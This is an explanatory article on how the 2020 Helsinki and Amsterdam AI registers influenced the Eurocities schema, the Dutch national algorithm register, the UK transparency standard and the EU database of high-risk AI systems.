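# How the Helsinki and Amsterdam AI registers shaped algorithmic transparency standards

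## What did Helsinki and Amsterdam publish in 2020?

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government body uses, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each entry describes one system. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Helsinki and Amsterdam opened the first city registers in September 2020, and that by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 such repositories worldwide.

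A register differs from older transparency tools mainly because the government publishes its whole portfolio of systems without being asked. Under a freedom of information law, a resident must already suspect that a system exists before asking about it. Which systems belong in a register is debatable. Peljto and colleagues quote a 2021 definition by Murad that covers only decision-making systems with some direct impact on citizens. The two cities were less strict. For example, one of the first systems Helsinki listed moves library books between branches.

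### The launch

Helsinki and Amsterdam announced their registers on 28 September 2020 at the Next Generation Internet Policy Summit, a virtual conference that the European Commission and the city of Amsterdam helped to organise. The technology press reported the launch as news that day, although a Dutch government page dates the registers to 2019. Both registers were beta versions. An Amsterdam official told VentureBeat that the city would extend its register to all of its algorithms after collecting feedback.

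Officials in both cities explained the project in terms of trust. In *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, Wray (2020) reported that Pasi Rautio, who managed Helsinki's data and AI work, said the city could use AI widely only if residents continued to trust it, and that openness was the way to keep that trust. Touria Meliani, Amsterdam's deputy mayor, spoke of creating "as much understanding about algorithms as possible".

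Dutch residents had particular reasons for distrust. Earlier in 2020, the District Court of The Hague had ruled that System Risk Indication (SyRI), a government tool for detecting social security fraud, violated the right to respect for private life. In 2021, the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) recounts that the tax office had relied on automated systems that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Commentators linked these cases to the registers, but neither Rautio nor Meliani mentioned fraud detection in the statements that Wray printed.

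The handful of descriptions that Helsinki and Amsterdam published was a step forward compared with New York City's earlier effort. New York set up a task force in 2017 to document its automated decision systems, but VentureBeat noted that its members later complained they could not get information about the algorithms city agencies used.

Saidot, a Finnish company, built both registers. In *AI registers*, the industry analyst Modjeska (2020) described its product as a back-end platform, the register itself and an interface for publishing it, which Saidot hosted. Modjeska knew of no other vendor in the field at the time. The software came with ready-made sets of fields that customers could adapt, so the two cities' registers are alike partly because they share a supplier. The same is true of at least one later register, Scotland's, which Peljto and colleagues report runs on the same platform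 and has no data schema (a fixed list of fields for every entry) of its own.

City departments did not have to register anything. Meeri Haataja, Saidot's chief executive, told The Batch for its article *Transparency for Smart Cities* that government agencies were taking part voluntarily "for now", to build and keep citizens' trust. The two cities also used different definitions of what belonged on the list. Amsterdam counted software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or to give advice. Helsinki counted machine learning, but also simpler programs that the public might think of as AI and experts might not. Departments' freedom to leave systems out could explain why the first lists were short, but the definitions could not, because both are broad. Amsterdam's, read literally, covers a good deal of ordinary statistical software.

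Helsinki's register had five entries at launch and Amsterdam's had three, according to *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (The Next Web, 2020). Four of Helsinki's entries were chatbots. One recommended library books, and the others answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. The fifth was the system that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam listed an automated parking control system, a tool that reads residents' complaints about public space and routes them to the right department, and an algorithm that ranks reports of illegal holiday rentals. Modjeska found a fourth Amsterdam entry in December 2020. In 2021, after Amsterdam had taken two entries down, Cath and Jansen still counted eight across the two cities.

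### The white paper

Alongside the registers, the cities issued a white paper, *Public AI Registers*, which proposed the format to other governments. Amsterdam Smart City, a local innovation platform, credits it to Linda van de Fliert, Rautio and Haataja. According to the summary on the City of Amsterdam's research site, *Public AI Registers* argues from the democratic principle that citizens can voice opinions on how officials use public authority, and that they should be able to do the same when a government hands part of that work to an algorithm. To do so, they need current, understandable information about how algorithms affect them and the grounds for algorithmic decisions.

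The authors define a register as a "standardised, searchable and archivable way to document the decisions and assumptions" made over the life of an algorithm, from development to dismantling. This is more demanding than a list of systems because it includes the reasoning behind each one. "Archivable" also implies that a reader should be able to find out later what the government said about a system it no longer runs.

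They then ask governments to be open about eight aspects of every algorithmic system:

- what the system is for and whom it affects
- who is accountable for it
- which datasets it uses
- how it processes them
- how the government guards against discrimination
- how people oversee the system
- what risks it carries and what the government does to reduce them
- explainability, where it applies: how the system arrives at its results

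Wray reported that the first entries described the datasets, how the system processes data, how the city ensures inclusion, the risks and the human oversight. For accountability, each entry also gave the name, department and contact details of a responsible person. Helsinki's *Parking chatbot* entry, for example, lists under datasets the map data that the chatbot uses, such as parking meters, payment zones and the boundaries of resident parking areas. Under data processing, it names the underlying product, IBM's Watson Assistant, and the data centre in Frankfurt from which IBM supplies it.

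According to the white paper, its eight aspects build on suggestions in research on AI ethics and human rights, policy papers and existing law. A later standard with similar headings may have drawn on the same sources, so similar headings alone are weak evidence that its drafters copied the two cities. When judging the paper's influence, it also matters that the proposal served as both a public standard and an advertisement for a product. The paper recommends that publishing this information become standard procedure across government AI projects, and it offers a documentation framework that any government organisation could use. It also credits Saidot's platform with running both model registers, and Saidot's chief executive is one of its three authors. That does not make the framework a bad one, and the paper invited others to improve it.

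### One entry: illegal holiday rentals in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's holiday-rental algorithm is the most similar to SyRI of the eight systems listed at launch, because it combines government records to estimate whether someone is breaking a rule. The city's executive board approved a trial in February 2020, seven months before the register opened. Marnix Bolkestein, head of housing supervision, said at the time that staff already analysed the same information by hand and that he hoped to need fewer people to find suspicious homes (DutchNews, 2020, *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets*).

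Amsterdam has since moved its descriptions into the national Dutch Algorithm Register. This account uses a machine-translated English version of the register's entry *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, which the city last changed on 10 September 2025. The entry's fields follow the national template, and its wording may differ from what Amsterdam published in 2020.

The description explains the algorithm's purpose clearly. Residents may let a home to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to at most four people, and must report it to the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report more suspected violations than inspectors can follow up at once. When a new report arrives, the algorithm estimates the risk that the home is illegally let, and staff use the estimate to decide which reports to investigate first. It makes no calculation for an address that nobody has reported, a limit that readers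 of the February news story, which referred to tracking people down, could easily have missed.

The data section is the most exact part. The population register gives the algorithm the names and birth dates of the registered occupants, the dates they moved in or out, and any date of death. The buildings register provides the type of dwelling (including whether it is social housing), the number of rooms, the floor area and the floor the front door is on. The case file provides the findings of any investigation, the outcome, the code of the employee who handled the case, and whether the person who made the report was anonymous. The model was trained on five years of earlier cases.

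Amsterdam also explains that the model is a random forest regression, which builds many decision trees and averages their results into one estimate. Each tree sorts cases by a series of questions about the data. Trees with too many layers fit the old cases closely but do badly on new ones (overfitting), so the developers studied how many layers to allow. To explain each estimate, the city uses SHAP, a technique that calculates how far each indicator pushed the estimate up or down. The employee sees that breakdown next to the result. This covers what the white paper calls explainability, at least for staff. The entry doesn't make clear whether the resident under investigation can see the breakdown. Its section on performance discusses overfitting further but gives no figure for how often the model is right.

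The city describes human oversight at length and fairly candidly. An inspector and a project enforcer establish whether there is an illegal rental after a preliminary investigation, a visit and a debriefing. The city acknowledges that the algorithm has "a substantial influence" on the order in which staff handle reports. To keep staff from trusting it too much, the city appointed someone to monitor the algorithm, wrote work instructions and had employees attend a workshop on the opportunities and risks of using algorithms.

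The entry covers risk in much less detail. Amsterdam names one affected party, the "potential offender", and one effect, that a report may get more or less priority than it otherwise would. The city says it has taken several measures to keep the estimates from resting on chance, but it describes only one, an extensive evaluation during a pilot phase, and does not give the results. It also does not discuss discrimination, although the model was trained on past reports and past inspections. If neighbours complained more about some households than others, the model could have learned that pattern along with the real signs of illegal letting. The field for the city's considerations in choosing the system is empty. The field for impact assessments, which are structured studies of a system's possible harms, is also empty, though a link further down leads to a document on the city's open-government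 site. Amsterdam filled in the impact assessment field for its parking control algorithm, listing a privacy scan, a data protection impact assessment and an ethical guide.

The 2020 version may have had more on these points, since VentureBeat wrote at the launch that entries covered how the city had assessed each algorithm for bias or risks. VentureBeat also said that entries named an official and their department. If the 2020 version did so, it had more on accountability than the current version, which gives only a general e-mail address.

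In its later entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam gives July 2022 as the start of use, almost two years after it first listed the system. That left residents time to object before the city began using it. The entry now lists the system as "out of use" without giving a reason, but still describes the pilot evaluation in the present tense.

### Helsinki's register since 2020

Helsinki kept its own site, and in September 2026 its overview page, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, had nine entries, four more than at the launch. Eight are chatbots, and the ninth is the library system. The parking chatbot, the book recommender and the library system remain from the original five. The separate pregnancy and health chatbots are gone, and Hester, a newer chatbot that combines several knowledge bases, now answers questions on both subjects. The other additions cover summer job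 vouchers, rental flats, invoices, outdoor activities and advice for people who have moved from abroad.

Some of these descriptions are dated. The city has marked the outdoor activities chatbot as no longer in use, so someone has edited the page and kept a retired system on view, in line with the white paper's idea of an archive. But the library system, introduced in May 2019, is "still in the deployment phase" more than seven years later, according to its entry. The overview page has no revision dates, so a reader cannot tell which descriptions are current. The city calls several of the chatbots rule-based, meaning they answer from questions and replies that its staff wrote in advance. No entry describes a generative model of the kind that became common after 2022.

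Helsinki still points people to the register. When the city adopted eight ethical principles for data and AI, including transparency, Wray (2023) noted in *Helsinki commits to explainable AI and human oversight* that the register lists the systems already in use. The city goes further on a page about its digital services, *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, where it describes the register as a constantly updated window on all the AI systems it currently uses. That is hard to reconcile with the register's nine entries. In principles dated 2 March 2026, the City of Helsinki (2026) states that it uses AI to support its communications and that AI will help its content producers, but no entry covers such a use.

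Rautio had been more cautious. He said that with almost 40,000 people working for the city and many projects under way, "we don't know if we have registered entirely all our algorithms", and that the definition of AI was also unsettled. Whittaker, who quotes him in *Does your city use AI?*, also describes how Helsinki is supposed to find new entries. The city set up specialist teams for AI and for data, and colleagues who start on something that might involve AI are likely to consult them, so the specialists can add the algorithm to the register. This method depends on staff consulting the specialists, and a department that buys a product containing AI without thinking of it as an AI project would have no reason to do so.

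The City Executive Office, the central administration, is formally responsible for the site, and the *English Accessibility Notice* names it as the administrator. The office approved the notice in September 2020. The same notice was still on the site in 2026, with its original list of defects to correct at the next system update.

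## How did two city registers become a shared data schema, and which cities used it?

The white paper gave other governments eight headings, but these were so broad that two cities could follow them and still publish descriptions that couldn't be compared. In 2022, Eurocities, a network of more than 200 large European cities, began working on this problem through its Digital Forum Lab, where member cities turn one another's good practice into common tools. It published the Algorithmic Transparency Standard on 19 January 2023. The core of the standard is a data schema that gives each field a name, a type and a description, and specifies the minimum that every entry should contain. Any city can use the standard for free.

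### From goals to fields

Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), a set of workshop slides, breaks the work into six steps. The cities first decided what goals a register should serve, then which functions it needs for those goals, and then what information those functions require. In the fourth step they turned the information into a template of coded fields, and in the fifth they validated the template. In the sixth they met regularly to discuss each city's progress on its own register.

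For example, if one goal is to let residents challenge a decision, each register entry needs a field for the objection procedure. The schema has such a field, though the cities may have arrived at it differently. Eurocities also marked several points at which the group had to set priorities, so the final list probably leaves out some of what the cities wanted.

The timetable ran from September to December 2022 and included drop-in meetings every two weeks, sessions by Rotterdam on preventing bias and by Amsterdam on working with algorithm registers, and a period of local piloting and feedback. Most of the cities had no register, so the pilots may have consisted only of filling in the template for a few systems. Eurocities also brought in a data expert, who tested and validated the schema with the cities' own specialists.

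Sources disagree about how many cities created the shared schema. Eurocities' press release, *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), credits nine cities in its headline but seven in its text: Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia. The other two are Amsterdam and Helsinki, whose registers the seven used as their example. Later accounts are also inconsistent. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *9 European cities set a common data algorithm register standard* refers to nine cities but names seven. CIDOB's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, an entry in an atlas of urban AI projects, lists Amsterdam among the creators but omits Helsinki and Bologna.

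Helsinki and Amsterdam both took some part in the work. Amsterdam had its session, and Eurocities interviewed Pasi Rautio of Helsinki as one of the participants for its article *How does your city use and manage your digital data?* (2023). According to the article, the seven cities used the existing registers to see what had worked and to discuss pitfalls. Tanguy De Lestre, who handled smart city policy for Brussels, valued people's willingness to talk about their failures.

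Eurocities' slides also define algorithm registers in almost the same words as the 2020 white paper by Linda van de Fliert, Rautio and Meeri Haataja, including the phrase "searchable and archivable". This shared wording is stronger evidence of influence than similar headings would be.

### The Dutch files

In March 2023, Eurocities directed cities to the website of a separate Dutch project, Algoritmeregister, to download version 0.3.1 of the schema. They could get it as a spreadsheet, a plain table or a JSON schema, which software can use to check whether an entry is complete.

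Eurocities also based its project site on the Dutch one. Its repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, *algorithmregister.github.io*, is a fork (a copy linked to its original) of an Algoritmeregister repository. The repository contains a general information website, so the fork alone shows only that Eurocities reused the Dutch project's web pages. The location of the schema files is stronger evidence that the two projects also shared the schema's fields.

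Contributors to the Dutch Algoritmeregister were discussing its standard on GitHub by July 2021, more than a year before the Eurocities timetable began. One of the first discussions was about the fields for organisation, department and competent authority. The contributor who opened it also proposed recording whether a system covered a municipality, a province or the whole country. The Eurocities schema has fields for the responsible organisation and the department. In *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, Wray (2023) reported that it also covers the geographical area.

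The version numbers are also consistent with this. Centric's *Inventarisatie algoritmes 2023* (2023), a software supplier's guide for Dutch municipalities, refers to version 0.4.0 as the latest standard, after consultation with ICTU, a body that runs digital projects for the Dutch government. Version 0.3.1 could be an earlier release in that series, but the numbering doesn't prove it.

It is harder to establish who ran the Dutch project. A contributor using the name jgroenen raised the question of outsourced processes in November 2021. The name resembles that of Johan Groenen, a partner at the firm Tiltshift, who helped start the city's data lab in 2015, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Johan Groenen*. Even if they are the same person, that would not show that the city ran the project. In May 2022 another contributor asked whether the project would publish its meeting notes, which might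 have shown who was in charge.

Amsterdam's documented contribution to the schema is therefore its register, its share of the white paper and its teaching session. It is not known whether its staff also wrote the field list. The Dutch project is the nearest known source for the fields.

### What the schema contains

Eurocities sorts the fields into six groups: basic information, use case, data, algorithm, oversight and metadata. The metadata fields describe the entry itself rather than the system.

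The data group is the most demanding. Peljto and colleagues examined version 0.3.1 in 2026 and found a required field for training data, separate from the one for source data. Source data is what the system processes in daily use, while training data is what its developers used to build it. For Amsterdam's holiday-rental algorithm, the source data would include the population register, and the training data would be the five years of earlier cases. A city that reported only source data would leave out the data most likely to carry old biases.

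The field on whether the data contains biases and how the city compensates for them is optional, so Amsterdam could have filled in every required field for the holiday-rental model without discussing bias.

The use case group has two fields for risk, one for the risks and one for a risk category. Having both should help, because readers learn little from a label such as "low" without the reasoning. However, Peljto and colleagues found that all the fields take free text, without structured sub-fields. Two cities could describe the same risk at very different lengths, and a computer could not easily compare the descriptions. The schema also has no field for attaching a model card, a standard technical summary of a machine learning model, so specialists can't move from the public description to a more detailed one.

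Under oversight, a city must describe how it monitors performance, how people can intervene and how someone can object. It must also state whether the use is descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive, a range that runs from summarising what has happened to recommending what to do. As Peljto and colleagues point out, these requirements are weak because participation is voluntary and nobody enforces them.

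The schema also has seven life-cycle stages, from planned to retired. A city can publish an entry before a system goes live, change the stage as the project advances, and leave the entry up after switching the system off. The stage stays accurate only if someone updates it, as Helsinki's outdated library entry shows.

### A sample entry: Amsterdam's parking scan cars

Amsterdam's first list included its parking control system, which Wray (2022), in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency*, described as licence plate recognition for parking management. The table shows how a short entry for the system might look in the Eurocities schema. Only the rows with a source in the last column are documented. The others are illustrative, and Amsterdam did not write them.

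| Group | Field | Sample content | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Name | Automated parking control | Cath and Jansen |
| Basic information | Responsible organisation | City of Amsterdam | Cath and Jansen |
| Basic information | Short description | Recognises licence plates for parking management | Wray |
| Use case | Decision-making process | Software flags cars without a valid payment or permit, and an inspector decides on a fine | Illustrative |
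| Use case | Risks | A misread plate leads to a fine for the wrong driver | Illustrative |
| Use case | Risk category | Low, because an inspector checks each case | Illustrative |
| Data | Source data | Photographs from the scan cars and a list of plates with the right to park | Illustrative |
| Data | Training data | Photographs of licence plates that people have labelled | Illustrative |
| Data | Data bias (optional) | Few foreign plates in the training photographs, so more errors on them | Illustrative |
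| Data | Data protection impact assessment | Carried out | Amsterdam's later entry in the Dutch national register |
| Algorithm | Methods and models | Image recognition | Illustrative |
| Algorithm | Considered alternatives | Inspectors who check cars on foot | Illustrative |
| Oversight | Performance monitoring | Monthly count of misread plates | Illustrative |
| Oversight | Human intervention | An inspector can reject any flag | Illustrative |
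| Oversight | Objection procedure | The driver can object to the fine in writing | Illustrative |

Some of these fields are hard to fill in even for a fairly simple system. A plate reader could count as descriptive, because it records where cars are, or as diagnostic, because the city uses the result to identify a missing payment. The one field the city could skip, on bias, is probably the most useful to a driver with a foreign plate.

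### Which cities published a register?

Eurocities wrote in January 2023 that all the cities in the project would "soon start publishing" their own registers. The table compares that promise with the public record. It draws on the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), which counts entries in the Dutch national register, and on earlier counts from Wray and from Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch local government (*Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes*, 2024).

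| City | Public register | Entries | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Own register from 2020, now part of the Dutch national register | 7 in December 2022, 69 in June 2026 | Dutch publication standard |
| Helsinki | Own register from 2020 | 7 in December 2022, 9 in September 2026 | Its own |
| Rotterdam | Dutch national register | 11 in February 2024, 28 in June 2026 | Dutch publication standard |
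| Eindhoven | Dutch national register | 6 in June 2026 | Dutch publication standard |
| Barcelona | Announced for 2023 | None documented | Eurocities schema planned |
| Brussels | Undecided in January 2023 | None documented | Eurocities schema for internal use |
| Bologna, Mannheim, Sofia | Covered only by Eurocities' general promise | None documented | Not known |

None of the four working registers clearly follows the Eurocities schema. Rotterdam and Eindhoven publish through the national register, which uses a different template. It lacks, for instance, the separate field for training data that Eurocities requires. Amsterdam closed its own register on 1 January 2025 and merged the contents into the national one, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Helsinki's entries still have headings from the white paper, such as datasets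 and data processing. The city's chief digital officer, Mikko Rusama, told Wray in 2022 that Helsinki was also using a metadata model to standardise its descriptions of algorithms, but he did not connect that model to Eurocities.

Taking part in the Eurocities project doesn't seem to explain which Dutch cities published most. The Hague and Utrecht were not among the seven participating cities, yet they had 43 and 45 entries in June 2026, well ahead of Rotterdam and Eindhoven, which did take part. The national register is a more likely reason why the Dutch cities have working lists at all. Entry counts also don't measure quality. In a document for its city council, Rotterdam's city government described its register as still developing and acknowledged that the quality of the fields had to improve.

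Barcelona made the firmest commitment outside the Netherlands. In *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023), the Ajuntament de Barcelona, the city council, promised that the common model would "come into operation in 2023" and let people look up each system's training data, legal framework and human supervision. Barcelona also became the contact point for other cities interested in the schema. Paula Boet Serrano, who managed the city's digital rights projects, told Wray that Barcelona would start with the algorithms that had the highest impact, and would consider residents' perceptions when judging impact. Her example was a language-processing tool that supports social workers. She thought its actual impact was modest because it did not deal with citizens directly, but people might see it as high because social services are a sensitive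 area. An entry on that tool would have been a bolder choice than Helsinki's chatbots. The council's promise and Boet Serrano's account describe plans, and do not show that a register opened.

Brussels was less sure that it wanted a register. De Lestre told Wray that the next step "might be an algorithm register, it might be something else", and that the region's data officer would use the standard. That would count as using the schema, though residents could not see it. The record shows only that Mannheim, Bologna and Sofia helped draft the schema. Peljto and colleagues do not mention a Mannheim register in their review of German initiatives, but they looked at the federal and state levels, so they could have missed a city register.

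Cities outside the group are linked more clearly to the two registers than to the schema. Wray wrote in 2022 that Toronto planned to follow the example of Amsterdam and Helsinki. The Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* recounts that Antibes, on the French Riviera, published an inventory of seven algorithms using a template from Etalab, the French government's open data team. Antibes evidently matched the length of Amsterdam's 2022 list without using the Eurocities fields.

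### Why so few registers followed

A shared schema helps a city describe an algorithm only once the city knows it exists, and officials had warned that finding algorithms would be harder than describing them. Rautio doubted whether Helsinki, with almost 40,000 staff, had registered everything. Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist for Amsterdam, said on a webinar in 2022 that "there are a lot of hidden algorithms in the city," meaning decision rules that someone had written into software long ago. Schmidt told Wray that filling the register was "the real hard part", and that finding and documenting systems took significant staff time.

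Cities also struggled to decide which algorithms to register. Martha Norrick, New York City's chief analytics officer, said on the same webinar that sorting a spreadsheet by one column is technically an algorithm, and that nobody wants to disclose every instance of it. Confidentiality clauses in suppliers' contracts could also prevent a city from publishing what it knew about a product it had bought. In Brussels, De Lestre worried about giving residents enough information without overloading them, and about colleagues who would see registration as an extra burden.

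Schmidt described a "mutual stranglehold" between governments and researchers. Public bodies fear criticism, so they share only what they are completely confident about, and researchers then complain that they see work too late to influence it. Amsterdam had released its register as a beta version partly to break this pattern. A detailed schema may reinforce it. Each extra field, above all one about bias or rejected alternatives, takes staff time and gives critics more to examine, so a cautious department has another reason to delay publishing. The detail that makes the Eurocities schema better than a bare list could also have made it harder to adopt, though no one appears to have tested this.

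Lodewijk Noordzij, who worked on the standard at Eurocities, told Wray that agreeing on what to disclose was "basically only the first step". He thought the schema also gave a city's business and technical teams something concrete to discuss, including which algorithms to register first, how to keep entries current and what to put in suppliers' contracts. A city could get those benefits without ever publishing a register, but they would be almost impossible to see from outside. Boet Serrano pointed out that everything the cities were doing was voluntary. She suggested that the next step might be a law requiring all public bodies to disclose how they use AI.

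## Did the registers influence Dutch, UK and EU transparency rules?

The Dutch government had already announced plans for a law like the one Boet Serrano later suggested. In a 2022 letter to parliament, available on the state publication site Officiële Bekendmakingen, it said it planned to set up an algorithm register and make its use a legal duty. The register opened in December 2022 without that law. The influence of the 2020 registers is easiest to document in the Dutch case, because Amsterdam helped with the national register from the start and later moved its own entries into it. British officials cited both cities but designed their own format. The evidence of influence on the EU's database of high-risk AI systems is circumstantial.

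### The Dutch national register

The Dutch House of Representatives called for a national register in 2021, the year the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Digital Government, a Dutch government news site, wrote in April 2026 that involving Amsterdam from the start had been "a natural choice". Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, said the city's experience with its own register had been an important inspiration, along with its efforts to make staff aware of responsible use.

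A statement from the ministry behind the national register is better evidence of influence than any similarity between the two websites. But Kewal made the statement in an article celebrating Amsterdam's role, and she didn't say which parts of the register came from the city. Parliament's demand would probably have led to some kind of register anyway.

Amsterdam also made a small contribution to the Algorithm Register's software, a template that other municipalities can start from. The register's *Release notes* (2024) record that in May 2024 editors gained a ready-made description of "Public space notifications", supplied by the city. Amsterdam's first list in 2020 included a tool that routes residents' complaints about public space, so the template probably describes that tool or its successor.

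Amsterdam merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, which reduced its management costs, according to Digital Government. The city gave up control of the format voluntarily, since the national rules would have let it keep its site. They allow local registers with extra fields, and a national entry can link to a local one.

By April 2026, more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 descriptions in the Algorithm Register. In June it listed 1,476, and the ministry aims to reach 1,600 in 2026. Some entries describe the same algorithm, because each entry can cover only one organisation. If 50 municipalities use the same program to remove names from documents, they should publish 50 entries. In February 2024, the register made this easier by introducing nine templates from suppliers that mainly serve municipalities, and it added one for anonymisation software the next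 month.

Publication still appears to be voluntary. In November 2024, the ministry wrote that no field was truly compulsory because there was no legal duty "yet". Since January 2024, organisations have been able to post an explanation of why they do not publish, which would make little sense if publication were strictly required. Digital Government's 2026 article refers to "participating" organisations and a target, which also suggests that publication is voluntary.

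### The Dutch publication standard

The ministry adopted the final version of its field list, 1.0, in December 2023 and required it for new entries from February 2024. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), a consultation text from the interior ministry, sets out 32 fields in four sections:

- general information, such as the name, status and contact details
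- responsible use, which covers purpose and impact, considerations, human intervention, risk management, legal basis and impact assessments
- operation, meaning the data, a technical explanation, the supplier and any public source code
- metadata, such as search terms and the version of the standard

Each organisation must also place its algorithm in one of three publication categories: high-risk AI systems, impactful algorithms or other algorithms. The ministry took the first category from the EU's AI Act, so EU law influenced the Dutch register in this respect.

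Although there is no legal duty, the website only publishes entries with a name, short description, organisation, status, contact details and category. If an organisation leaves many of the other fields empty, including risk management and impact assessments, the website displays "field not filled in", so readers can at least see the gap, as they can in Amsterdam's holiday-rental entry.

The Dutch standard is weaker than the Eurocities schema on training data. It has a single text field for source data, training data or both, so a city can complete it by describing only the source data.

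The Dutch standard covers risk in a single text of up to 2,500 characters on how the organisation handles technical, legal, financial or ethical risks, with discrimination as one of the suggested topics. It lacks the Eurocities schema's separate risk category. The publication category only partly makes up for this because its classes are broad, and two "impactful" algorithms could differ greatly in how likely they are to harm someone.

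The ministry asks organisations to use the "considerations" field to weigh advantages against disadvantages and name the alternatives they considered. Its example is a parking scan car, which checks more cars than people can. In the ministry's view, this justifies a higher chance of a wrong fine, since drivers can object. In practice, state auditors found almost only advantages listed in the field, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026).

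The Dutch and Eurocities standards differ but probably share an origin. Each Dutch entry records which version of the standard it follows, and the permitted values are 0.3.0, 0.3.1, 0.4.0 and 1.0.0. The Eurocities schema is also numbered 0.3.1. Eurocities most likely used an early draft from the series that the ministry later finished.

### The UK's transparency standard

In its National Data Strategy of September 2020, the UK government promised to explore ways of making algorithms more transparent. The two registers opened that same month, so the government's interest probably did not begin with them. The consultation on the strategy then produced a recommendation to use algorithm registers, with Amsterdam and Helsinki as the examples.

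The UK government published the first version of what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) on 29 November 2021. *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), the Central Digital and Data Office's blog post announcing it, counted Helsinki and Amsterdam among a few pioneers. It also named New York City, which had published a report on its tools, and the French and Dutch governments, which had issued guidance. A year later, in the OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the UK team again cited Helsinki, Amsterdam and New York as existing examples.

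British officials clearly knew about the registers, but they did not credit the cities with a particular field or rule in either text. They were more specific about their own work. In workshops, officials and outside experts listed the information they wanted public bodies to publish. The team sorted the answers into categories and checked whether public bodies already collected that information. It then worked with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (a government advisory body) and the research firm BritainThinks on a three-week study in which members of the public ended by designing their own transparency measures.

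That study led to the standard's most distinctive feature, its two tiers. Tier 1 briefly tells the general public how and why an organisation uses a tool and where to find out more. Tier 2 is for experts, such as journalists and academics, and covers five subjects: who is responsible, what the tool does, how people oversee it, which data it uses, and its risks and impact assessments. The study also found that people might not read individual records but felt reassured that experts could. Neither city's register had separate tiers for different readers.

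From January to June 2022, more than ten public sector teams tried out the standard. Six reports followed, from bodies including police forces and regulators. The government also discussed the standard with nearly 100 representatives of private companies.

The first field list, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), has 37 fields. The table compares it and the later Dutch standard with the eight aspects in the cities' white paper.

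| White paper, 2020 | UK standard, version 1.1 | Dutch standard, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and people affected | Description, scope and benefits | Purpose and impact |
| Accountability | Organisation, team and job title of the senior owner | Organisation and contact address |
| Datasets | Names, contents and use in training, testing or operation | One text on data in use, data used in development, or both |
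| Data processing | Type of model and link to the system architecture | Technical explanation |
| Non-discrimination | No separate field | No separate field, but the risk instructions mention it |
| Human oversight | Human decisions, staff training and appeals | Human intervention |
| Risks and their reduction | Risks, with their descriptions and mitigations | Risk management |
| Explainability | Information given to the decision-maker | No separate field, but the risk instructions mention it |

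Most of the white paper's aspects appear in both standards, but almost any sensible description of an algorithm would include them, so the differences are more informative. Neither government kept a separate field for discrimination. The cities' first entries named a responsible official, while the UK asked only for a job title. The UK also added four fields on outside suppliers, including their terms of access to government data, a subject that has no heading of its own in the white paper. If the British team started from the cities' list, they changed it considerably.

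A later revision shows that similar fields can have different origins. In version 4, from May 2025, the UK reorganised the data section so that readers could distinguish the data used to develop a model from the data it uses in operation. Eurocities had made much the same distinction more than two years earlier, but the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) attributes the update to feedback from people who had filled in the template.

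Making the UK standard compulsory had a much more visible effect than publishing it. The government phased in the requirement from March 2024. By May 2025 the public repository held 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which means the voluntary years had produced about six. But the Dutch register is far larger without a legal duty, so compulsion can't be the only factor. Scope may explain part of the gap. The UK requires records only for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, while the Dutch register also accepts "other" algorithms, such as one that predicts when a waste container will be full.

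The requirement covers all government departments, along with arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard to the rest of the public sector, including local councils, the closest British counterparts to Helsinki and Amsterdam. Some councils take part voluntarily, such as Camden Council in London, which has published a record on a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent.

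Scotland's register is more directly connected to the two cities because it runs on the same Saidot platform, but this doesn't show that Scottish officials chose the platform because of Helsinki or Amsterdam.

### The EU database

The European Commission helped to circulate the Eurocities schema. Its Public Buyers Community, a platform for public procurement officials, reposted the network's article about the schema in its AI procurement section. *The AI transparency standard is out*, published on Living-in.eu, a site for a European movement of cities, also linked to both original registers. Both pages largely repeat Eurocities' publicity, so they are evidence that the schema circulated but not that the Commission adopted it. They also appeared too late to influence the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

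The AI Act approaches registration differently from the cities. The European Commission's *Article 49* page explains that providers (organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed) must register themselves and their high-risk systems, and that public authorities must register their use of these systems. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, an authority finds the system it plans to use in the database and selects it, and private users may do the same voluntarily.

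A city register lists the systems one government uses, whether or not they are risky. The EU database will cover systems in sensitive fields such as education, policing and employment, including those made and used by private companies, so Helsinki's library and parking chatbots would probably not appear in it.

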